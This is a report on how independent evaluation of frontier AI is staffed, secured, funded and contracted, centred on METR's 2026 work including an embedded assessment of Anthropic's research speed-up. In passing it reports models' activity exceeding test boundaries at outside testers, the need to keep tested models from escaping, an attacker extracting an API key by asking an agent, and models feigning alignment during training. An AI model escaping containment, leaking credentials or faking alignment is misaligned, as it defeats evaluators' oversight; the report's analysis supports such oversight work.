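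Organisations can form mixed teams without waiting for any of this. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to combine technical testing with interviewing, experiments and knowledge of the setting where people use the system. They cite a proposal for accessibility testing in which people with disabilities join the team that tries to make a system fail. For a frontier developer, a team might include a former AI company engineer, a security specialist from banking and an experienced fraud investigator. The manager would have to make sure the team does not automatically defer to the engineer in every technical disagreement.

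### Security as a job

Evaluators have things worth stealing, including access to unreleased models. In August, METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents from earlier in the year. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either, but calls both near misses.

In the March incident, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An application written with AI was supposed to require a Google login, but a bug silently turned the check off and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets software use a model on the key owner's account. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits for public models.

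The stolen credits were worth more than METR's top salary. METR was slow to notice the theft because evaluations normally use huge amounts of computing, and tests of unreleased models produce many strange errors. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill, and the key had no spending limit.

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. METR took nearly all its public services offline. Around the same time, its public transcript viewer had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data, including some sensitive material that should not have been in the viewer's database. METR disconnected the viewer from the database, then reconnected it a few days later without noticing the bug.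 An independent security researcher found the bug and received a reward. The attackers had probed the same connection, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

METR already had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of security controls at a single date. It has since hired a security lead, plans to add a full-time engineer and has bought more help from its consultants, Calif. Researchers now need a security review before they put an application online. This review may matter as much as the new security roles, because the March incident started with a researcher's own server, outside METR's systems.

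Security staff also have to stop the models under test from escaping the test environment. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models' activity had gone beyond the limits of the tests at two outside testing partners. METR's first scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that its agents had hacked anyone. A small team could easily watch for intruders but neglect to monitor the agents, which requires different tools.

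An organisation that only runs human trials needs less security than other evaluation organisations, but more than it might expect. METR puts access to models without their usual safeguards in the second most sensitive of its four categories, and Active Site gave 77 novices that kind of access. Such a trial needs someone to issue the participants' accounts, monitor them for unusual use and close them on the last day.

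## Paying for evaluation

When a frontier developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model and its test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses these documents to find out who pays for outside evaluation. It lists every evaluation in 75 public system cards and matches each to its evaluator and funders.

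The study mapped 519 evaluations, about seven per card. Developers ran 68% of them internally, and others ran the remaining 166 or so, about two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The funding came from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would predict.

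These shares are based on the number of evaluations, not on money or effort, so a quick benchmark run may count as much as a month of red-teaming. The researchers could also see only what evaluators and funders disclose, so any secret payments are missing.

System cards also leave out much of the evaluation that outsiders do after a release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined how 186 developer release reports and 183 post-release evaluation sources covered subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact. The mapping of system cards is therefore better evidence of whose work developers cite than of who evaluates AI.

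### Donations

In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months. AVERI's budget comes to about $460,000 per person per year, and at that rate $71 million would support METR's 35 staff for more than four years. METR plans to expand its work, so the money will probably run out sooner.

METR names many supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. With so many donors, METR should be able to survive losing one, unless two or three provide most of the money. Readers can't tell whether they do, because METR's public list doesn't include amounts.

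METR's *Why donate?* rules out gifts made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction, but the policy used to be looser. In an earlier appeal, apparently from 2025, METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on a forum for effective altruists, said METR would accept donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts stayed below half of its funding. Employees of the companies under assessment could therefore have supplied nearly half of METR's budget, which was far too much. METR can refuse this money now because other donors have been generous. A new organisation may find it harder to turn down well-paid engineers who worry about AI and want to help.

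The rule covers employees but doesn't mention investors. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn has warned about the dangers of AI for many years and is unlikely to want lenient reviews. But an investor can lose money when an evaluation delays a product, so an evaluator should ask large donors about their shares as well as their jobs.

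Donors also influence which questions evaluators study. An evaluator funded by donors who fear a loss of control over AI will find it easier to raise money for studies of that risk than for studies of hiring software. It may also face some pressure to find something alarming. METR has several times concluded that a risk was low, which suggests that it can resist this pressure, but a smaller organisation that relies on a single worried donor might not be able to.

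### Grants mixed with paid work

Epoch AI's finances are easier to examine because its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with their amounts. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Its nine listed grants since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million given in October 2026. All other donations with listed amounts total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving has provided roughly 96% of the disclosed total.

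Epoch AI depends heavily on funding from Coefficient Giving, although Coefficient Giving does not build AI. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch AI would have to find another large donor or shrink.

Epoch AI's published list of paid work includes evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, consultations for the European AI Office, and several projects for OpenAI, including an audit of the data in the FrontierMath benchmark. It does not say how much these clients paid. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidise its clients, and it puts any profit back into its mission, mainly public research. When choosing projects, it looks for work it can publish and for full editorial independence over the results.

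These rules are sensible, and a new nonprofit could copy the pricing rule straight away. But clients still influence which projects exist. The trouble over FrontierMath came from poor disclosure, not a lack of editorial control.

Epoch AI also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge for a group that studies the whole industry, but an organisation that judges individual companies should avoid it. If the portfolio included shares in Google's parent company, Epoch AI would own part of a client whose models it evaluates.

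### Government money

Esposito and Zhang want governments to pay for benchmarks as they pay for other scientific measurement, through public institutes like NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The law would protect these institutes from developers' interests, and their budgets would reflect how fast models improve. They would also run programmes to find and pay expert evaluators, whom the market may pay less than their work is worth to society.

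Public funding is uneven, with AISI's budget several times CAISI's. Governments also hire outside organisations, though METR says its contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

Donors pay for some of the outside help that regulators receive. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes two such grants from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. It gave $500,000 to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people, which FAR.AI was developing for a consortium serving the AI Office. It gave another $200,000 to Apart Research, a nonprofit running a six-month task force on the same subject. The AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers in August 2026, and Founders Pledge thought the office lacked the capacity to use them properly.

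FAR.AI had already shown that such tests can change a product. It found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, though the model refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

So the money probably did some good, and it arrived faster than a new public budget would have. But a government that gets evaluations for free has less reason to pay for them next time, and donors gain some say over which risks a regulator can test. To help defend public funding, Founders Pledge also gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work in support of Britain's AI safety institutions. It believes political support for them has weakened.

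### When the developer pays

By far the largest sums come from the industry. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work.

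If Anthropic spreads its share evenly, it will spend $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its best six months. The money is for building capacity, so it may pay for recruitment, training and software as well as assessments. Either company could also spend less than expected.

The arrangement's main weakness is its funding, and Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet.

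Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but that doesn't protect the evaluation. Accenture has a reason to keep its client happy, as the credit rating agencies did. It also has other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under their December 2025 partnership, the two companies are jointly investing in a centre inside Accenture that designs new products using Claude.

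To earn back its own billion, Accenture will probably have to sell evaluations to other developers. It could attract them with a reputation for rigour, if governments and customers come to demand rigorous reports, or with a reputation for being easy to work with. At present the law rarely requires a developer to satisfy anyone in particular, so a reputation for being easy to work with may be worth more.

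Kalkar and colleagues propose, at a minimum, barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. American law already bars financial auditors from selling many services to the companies they audit. This would not settle Accenture's case, because Accenture mostly sells Claude-based services to other businesses, not advice to Anthropic. A rule for AI evaluators should therefore also cover money they make from the developer's products.

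A developer can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms, can order a firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays either way. It is much safer for the regulator to appoint the reviewer. Anthropic's payments to Accenture would worry people less if a regulator had picked Accenture and could replace it.

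### Free models and computing

Many evaluators that refuse a developer's money accept free use of its models or credit towards the normal price. The founder of METR listed this among METR's conflicting incentives in the post that set out its old donation policy, and added that several companies also gave free access for research unconnected to a particular evaluation.

This support has become valuable because tests of AI agents are expensive to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. The $400,000 of free computing for the Hugging Face investigation would have paid for about ten such leaderboards. METR was slow to notice the theft of about $600,000 worth of free credit in March, so its ordinary use of such credit is probably worth millions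 of dollars a year.

Free credit can make an evaluation better. In one set of tests described by Hugging Face, the cost of the same tasks varied 33-fold depending on how researchers set up the agent. An evaluator that pays for every token is tempted to choose a cheap set-up or stop early, and may then underestimate what the model can do. With free credit, it can afford a more expensive set-up and longer runs.

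A developer that gives an evaluator credit can stop it at any time, perhaps halfway through a study that is going badly for the developer. The evaluator can ask for a written promise to supply a fixed amount until the study ends, and can keep some money in reserve to finish the work without the developer's help. Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI include $600,000 for computing, so at least one large donor is willing to pay for it.

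Evaluators should also publish the value of the free credit they receive from developers, at normal prices, next to the donations they receive. This figure would show how much an evaluator would have to raise if a developer withdrew its credit, which matters more for the evaluator's independence than what the credit costs the developer. The developer's cost is lower than the figure, because it pays only for running its own machines.

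### A voluntary pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common AI Assessment Fund. AI companies would pay into it, and the fund would select and pay the assessors, so no company would hire its own assessors. The idea comes partly from TÜV, Germany's safety inspection bodies. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers, and it later grew into the first TÜV.

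Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. At mid-2025 spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion, the leading companies would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare these sums to the average audit fees of large American companies. The fund would grow automatically with the industry, and philanthropists could add to it.

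The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money, for example by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would then run the Assessment Fund, taking advice from industry and civil society. Keeping the companies out of the administration may also ease the competition concerns that arise when rivals pool their money. The proposal has several other safeguards:

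- Assessors would need a record of red-teaming and strong security of their own.
- The fund would keep a list of approved methods and update it as the technology changed.
- An assessor working with a single company would have to hand over to another after a set period.
- Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The proposal's great advantage is that it could start without a new law. But because contributions would be voluntary, the fund could easily lose its money. A company that disliked a report could stop paying, and its competitors might then question whether to continue. The administrator would know this when choosing assessors, even if no company made a threat. It is also unclear how the fund could sanction a company that is free to leave.

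Companies could also capture the fund at the beginning, because the Frontier Model Forum's members would provide the first money and might expect to help write the first rules. A company wouldn't need to influence individual assessors if it could keep an evaluation method that was inconvenient for it off the approved list for two years.

The contribution formula also favours developers that rent much of their computing from cloud companies over those that own their data centres. Rent does not normally count as capital spending, so a developer that rents could pay very little while training equally dangerous models. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis, although outsiders would find it hard to check.

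Payment in advance would reduce the threat of companies withdrawing their funding. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, is funded through a trust. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta committed $130 million over six years and cannot take it back. Trustees also have to consent before a board member's contract ends early. But Meta decides whether to top up the trust, so the board is presumably most secure just after a payment and least secure as the money runs low. An assessment fund could reduce this problem by asking companies to renew their funding two or three years before the money runs out.

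### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose licensed evaluators and a law requiring companies to pay for them. They argue that developers should pay because developers create the risks, profit from them and know the most about them, yet may spend too little on understanding them. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their products since 1992.

An oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a fund administrator would collect the money, assign the work and pay for it. The administrator would sit inside the oversight body but be governed separately, with no role for companies or evaluators. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and an independent auditor would audit its accounts and publish the results every year. Companies would pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how many model families they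 had, how much these changed and how complicated the assessments were.

The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

- Core verification pays for the assessments and for continued monitoring.
- A protected reserve pays for repeat studies, retesting and incident response. Documented evidence of a need releases the money, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto the work.
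- An account for shared methods and new entrants gives time-limited grants for training, proficiency tests and methods that everyone can reuse.
- Public reporting covers the cost of compiling and publishing overall findings.
- Administration and oversight covers the register of evaluators, security, appeals and audits.

The reserve and the shared-methods account would be especially useful to a dedicated organisation. Few customers will pay to repeat someone else's trial, or for a team to improve its tasks between trials, even though both make the next result more reliable.

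Evaluators would compete for work by submitting evaluation plans. A committee whose members served fixed terms would first reject plans with inadequate methods, security, expertise or staffing, then compare prices. If several evaluators qualified, the administrator would rotate the work or hold a competition. The company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not choose its own evaluator.

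The administrator would pay when the evaluator reached agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection, delivering evidence that others could inspect and submitting the final assessment. An evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator could pay without seeing the findings, which would make it harder to reward the ones it liked.

Milestones would work well for a trial like Active Site's, where the researchers know in advance how many people they need and how long the sessions will last. They would suit an incident investigation less well. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, took three times as many days on site as OpenAI had planned. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators change their plans if they documented and justified the changes. Somebody at the fund would have to approve the extra money within days, so the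 incident reserve should have simpler rules than the other accounts.

Paying evaluators the same whatever they find gives them little direct reason to be accurate, unlike Gujarat's accuracy payments. But a careless evaluator would do badly in quality reviews, get less work and perhaps lose its licence. Relying on these penalties is probably the best available approach where nobody can measure the right answer.

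Competition could favour big firms, because a detailed plan takes weeks to write and a consultancy can absorb the cost of losing several bids more easily than a nonprofit with 12 staff. The fund could use the account for new entrants to pay a modest fee for every plan that passes the first review.

Compulsory payment would stop companies from withdrawing from the fund but would leave them other ways to influence it. They could still give technical advice on the requests for bids, and a request that specifies narrow tests will limit what the evaluations can find. The committee would also need members who understand frontier models and have no ties to developers or evaluators, and such people are scarce.

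A public body would approve the fund's fees, so politicians could deprive the fund of money without abolishing it, as the PCAOB's budget cut shows. A law fixing the fee formula for five years would make this harder, as would a reserve large enough to cover a year's work.

### Two trials a year for six companies

A pooled fund would have to raise little money to carry out Righetti's plan for trials every six months. If each trial cost $1.9 million, as Active Site's did, two would cost $3.8 million a year. Six companies sharing this equally would pay about $633,000 each.

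| Source of money | Amount | Years of trials it would buy at $3.8 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Free computing for the Hugging Face investigation | $0.4 million | 0.1 |
| CAISI's annual budget | $10 million | 2.6 |
| Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI | $22.7 million | 6 |
| METR's commitments from six months of 2026 | $71 million | 19 |
| One year of the AI Assessment Fund, with six companies | $60 million to $300 million | 16 to 79 |
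| Anthropic's expected investment over five years | At least $1 billion | At least 263 |

The $3.8 million would buy trials like the original one, with no separate result for each company's model. On the assumptions in the earlier worked example, giving a model its own group of participants adds $500,000 per trial. The internet group costs $450,000 per trial, and the year's fixed costs are $950,000. Two trials of six models would then cost

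$$0.95 + 2 \times (0.45 + 6 \times 0.5) = 7.85 \text{ million dollars}$$

or about $1.3 million per company. A fund also has to pay for administration, repeat studies and public reports. If 60% of its money went on the trials themselves, it would need about $13.1 million a year, or $2.2 million per company. This is still less than a quarter of the smallest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggest, and about 1% of what Anthropic would spend each year on the work with Accenture.

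A company that left the fund would save only a couple of million dollars, so fear of a bad result would be a more likely reason to leave than the price. If the other five kept testing its model, each one's share of the trial costs would rise from about $1.3 million to $1.6 million. They could afford that, but they might need the departing company's help to get a version of the model without its usual filters. The fund's founding agreement should therefore require each member to keep supplying its models until any trial already under way has finished.

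The calculation covers only laboratory trials. Embedded teams need many more people with high salaries, and a fund for them would have to be closer to the size Koivula and Tlaie propose. A small fund for trials could come first. If six companies each paid $4.4 million into an irrevocable trust, the money would cover two years of trials and the fund's other costs. The organisation running the trials could then hire permanent operations staff and complete four rounds before asking for more money.

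## Agreeing access, independence and publication

An evaluator with money and staff still needs a developer's agreement before it can study an unreleased model or read internal records. Brundage and colleagues describe these agreements as bespoke contracts that leave developers with substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. The public rarely sees the terms, but METR states the main ones at the top of its reports. Those terms varied considerably across its work in 2026.

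### Terms to settle before the start

Evaluators need to agree with the developer what they may see. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to what the audit has to establish. An evaluator's agreement should name the specific records and people, since nobody can enforce a general promise of deep access. A few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a stricter confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarise information that is too sensitive to share. This is riskier, so an evaluator who accepts it should be able to check a sample of the summaries against the originals.

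The length of access matters as much as its depth. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access through its programming interface, with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026). METR ran only a few tests and relied mainly on background information and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. An evaluator with so little time should at least count the access period from the day the access works.

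The parties also have to agree on who sets the research question. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures, instead of only confirming the ones a company has chosen, and to change the scope if they find something unexpected. Developers reasonably want limits, because an open-ended inquiry takes up their researchers' time. A workable compromise is to fix the main question in the contract, but let the evaluator propose additions and report any that the developer refuses.

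A developer will usually want to read the draft. It should have the chance to correct mistakes, but it is hard to allow this without also letting it soften the conclusions. METR handled this well in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes that Anthropic was going to make to the report. It explained the differences in an appendix and advised readers to use the original. For Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, but readers can't tell from the final text alone who wrote which sentence.

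Developers also omit information from their own reports, and the contract should specify whether the evaluator may comment on these omissions. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a staff survey and internal monitoring for signs of faster research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark where such evidence influenced the reviewers, but does not judge whether Anthropic should have published it.

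The last thing to settle is who reads the full report. Brundage and colleagues would send unredacted reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted copy. This would be better than a redacted report alone, because someone with power over the company would have read the evidence.

Evaluators would get better terms if they all asked for the same ones. Otherwise a developer can choose whichever evaluator asks for least. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for this reason. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedding could provide some of these terms, but a common minimum only helps if evaluators turn down work that falls below it, which is hard for a new organisation that needs its first big study.

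### Three METR engagements compared

METR's terms for three pieces of work in 2026 differed more than one might expect from a single evaluator.

| | Frontier Risk Report, published in May | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Evidence | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public records | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
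| Company's power over publication | Approve the release of non-public evidence, with no editorial control | Veto the whole review or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What the company removed | Nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where METR noted it | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but did not use it, probably because the review contained little worth hiding. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the risk report. After Anthropic commented, they made small changes to the wording and method but changed no conclusions. By November METR had seen far more sensitive material, and a narrower right to redact did much more damage.

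A veto can also bias the published reviews in ways that readers can't detect from those reviews alone. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, four of them critical, and the developer blocks two of the critical ones. Readers will see eight reviews, two of them critical, so the share of critical reviews falls from 40% to 25%. An evaluator may also tone down a draft to get it approved. A simple remedy for the first problem is a contractual right to announce that the developer blocked a review. The second is harder to fix without removing the veto.

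The terms of the Frontier Risk Report seem the best of the three. According to METR's posts on Backlist, the companies could withhold their own evidence but could not edit METR's argument. Covering four companies in one report probably also helped, because a company that blocked much more than the others risked looking bad.

When a developer redacts something, the evaluator should be free to describe what kind of material is missing. After METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions in an online comment: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. None had affected the conclusions. For its November reports on Anthropic, METR had the right to say whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material. Readers could therefore tell that the Anthropic redactions were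 much more serious than those in the GPT-5 report.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November assessment is the most detailed account so far of an outside team working inside a frontier developer. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI helping with the research. If AI speeds up AI development, outsiders will have less time to notice a dangerous model and respond.

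According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 person-weeks. Most of this work took place before 15 October, when Anthropic announced the embedded team. METR used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

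The team held about 15 interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It also saw detailed measures of model training and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

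One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this made a real difference (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). Recent internal models made it much harder to argue that there had been a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, as someone who looked only at public models could. They also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

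Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. On this measure, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

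The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other choices in the analysis affect the estimate more. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how hard the tasks are assumed to be, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's older scores understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A reader who saw only this analysis could reasonably believe that the speed-up was small.

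METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI added 0.8, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. If the new rate is really 1.3, AI added only 0.24. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence, because developers in an earlier trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

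Readers cannot check much of the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. A table in METR's report lists what the team saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The details of bottlenecks are a particular loss because, in Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw nothing that would prevent research from accelerating further. That is among the most worrying conclusions in the assessment, and without those details it is one of the hardest for outsiders to test.

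METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Publishing the evidence might not have resolved this uncertainty, but if experts can reasonably interpret the same data differently, it is more important that other experts can see it.

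Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the information could speed up other developers, is a serious one, and people who fear that AI is moving too fast should share this concern. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction served.

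The access exposed one important difference between what Anthropic said in public and in private. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, but an evaluator who had read only the public report could not have known how close that estimate was to two.

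METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Records of this division are among those Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see, and they would matter a great deal if a company promised to put more effort into safety. METR also said its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

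The team member who was in talks with Anthropic about a job received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Such a review can catch a biased sentence or calculation, but is less likely to reveal that a question was left out.

### What each assurance level allows an auditor to conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company.

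AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading developers. At this level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

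The October review would rank low on this scale because it was based on one document that Anthropic wrote. The November assessment is harder to place, but it probably falls between the first two levels. METR had far more access than outsiders normally get, which points towards AAL-2, but it studied only one question and could not insist on seeing a record. The assessment did not rule out deception, since Anthropic supplied the data.

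The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, but the November assessment shows that readers also need to know how much of the auditor's reasoning is open to inspection. A second label for published evidence would help. It could simply show whether the public can check all, some or none of the evidence behind each main conclusion.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting a team of embedded evaluators. They would verify that Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

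When Anthropic announced the first team in October, it said it could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information on the public's behalf and publish their evidence and conclusions. They should be independent and understand how evaluations can go wrong, for example when a model pretends during training to share its developer's aims. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, which it pays, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

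Gyges objects most strongly to the comparison with banks. A bank supervisor works for the government, has legal powers and can stay when the bank wants it to leave, none of which is true of METR. Gyges calls the comparison a malicious lie, which goes further than the evidence, since Amodei may have chosen a poor analogy. But Gyges is right that the analogy is poor, because "supervisor" suggests a power to give orders, and METR can only observe and publish, within limits that Anthropic helps to set.

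The November assessment partly supports Gyges's complaint that METR has too few staff. Two and a half people were enough to study one important question well, but they could not have watched the whole company, and six people can't either. An embedded team is better understood as a group of researchers with unusually good access to one or two subjects.

Gyges argues that an evaluator which refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars isn't independent. Gyges accepts that METR would not sell the tokens, so they do not enrich it as cash would. But METR says it uses tokens from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would disrupt much of its work.

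Gyges also traces where METR's donations come from. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but admits being unable to prove it. These links are too indirect to show that anyone influenced METR's findings, but readers would still want to know about them, so evaluators could disclose where their large institutional donors get their money.

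METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to be critical. It publicly faulted the evidence in Anthropic's February report, and it drew attention to the November redactions knowing that it might lose access as a result. Its results also don't appear to have been decided in advance. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the evidence appears to have changed their minds.

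The record doesn't settle the matter, because nobody outside METR can see the criticisms it chose not to make. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to publicly review METR's conflicts of interest. METR should do this, because it would cost little relative to its budget, and a firm with no friends in AI could ask questions that METR's staff might find awkward to ask each other.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that researchers can't develop safety standards if the public has to accept an evaluator's opaque judgement, because researchers learn which evidence is reliable by arguing about it. This objection would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said, according to EconoTimes, that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. METR cannot publish Anthropic's training data, but it could publish its questions and calculations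 so that a second team could repeat them at OpenAI or Google.

Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as saying, from her reading of the November assessment, that Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. People who agree with Cotra and people who disagree would both need the redacted evidence to make their case properly.

### Which objections a contract can meet

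Some of these problems come from weak contracts, and evaluators can fix them at the next negotiation, but others remain even when the contract is well drafted.

| Problem | What a contract can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ends access early | Fix a minimum period and let the evaluator publish what it has found | Make the developer sign again |
| The developer withholds a record | List the records in advance and let the evaluator report refusals | Reveal records that the evaluator does not know about |
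| The developer redacts too much | Require a reason for each redaction and send disputes to a neutral reader | Bind a developer that will not accept a neutral reader |
| An evaluator may join the developer | Require both sides to declare talks, and move the evaluator to other work | Remove old friendships or a shared outlook |
| One small team misses something | Admit a second team with the same access | Create more qualified people |

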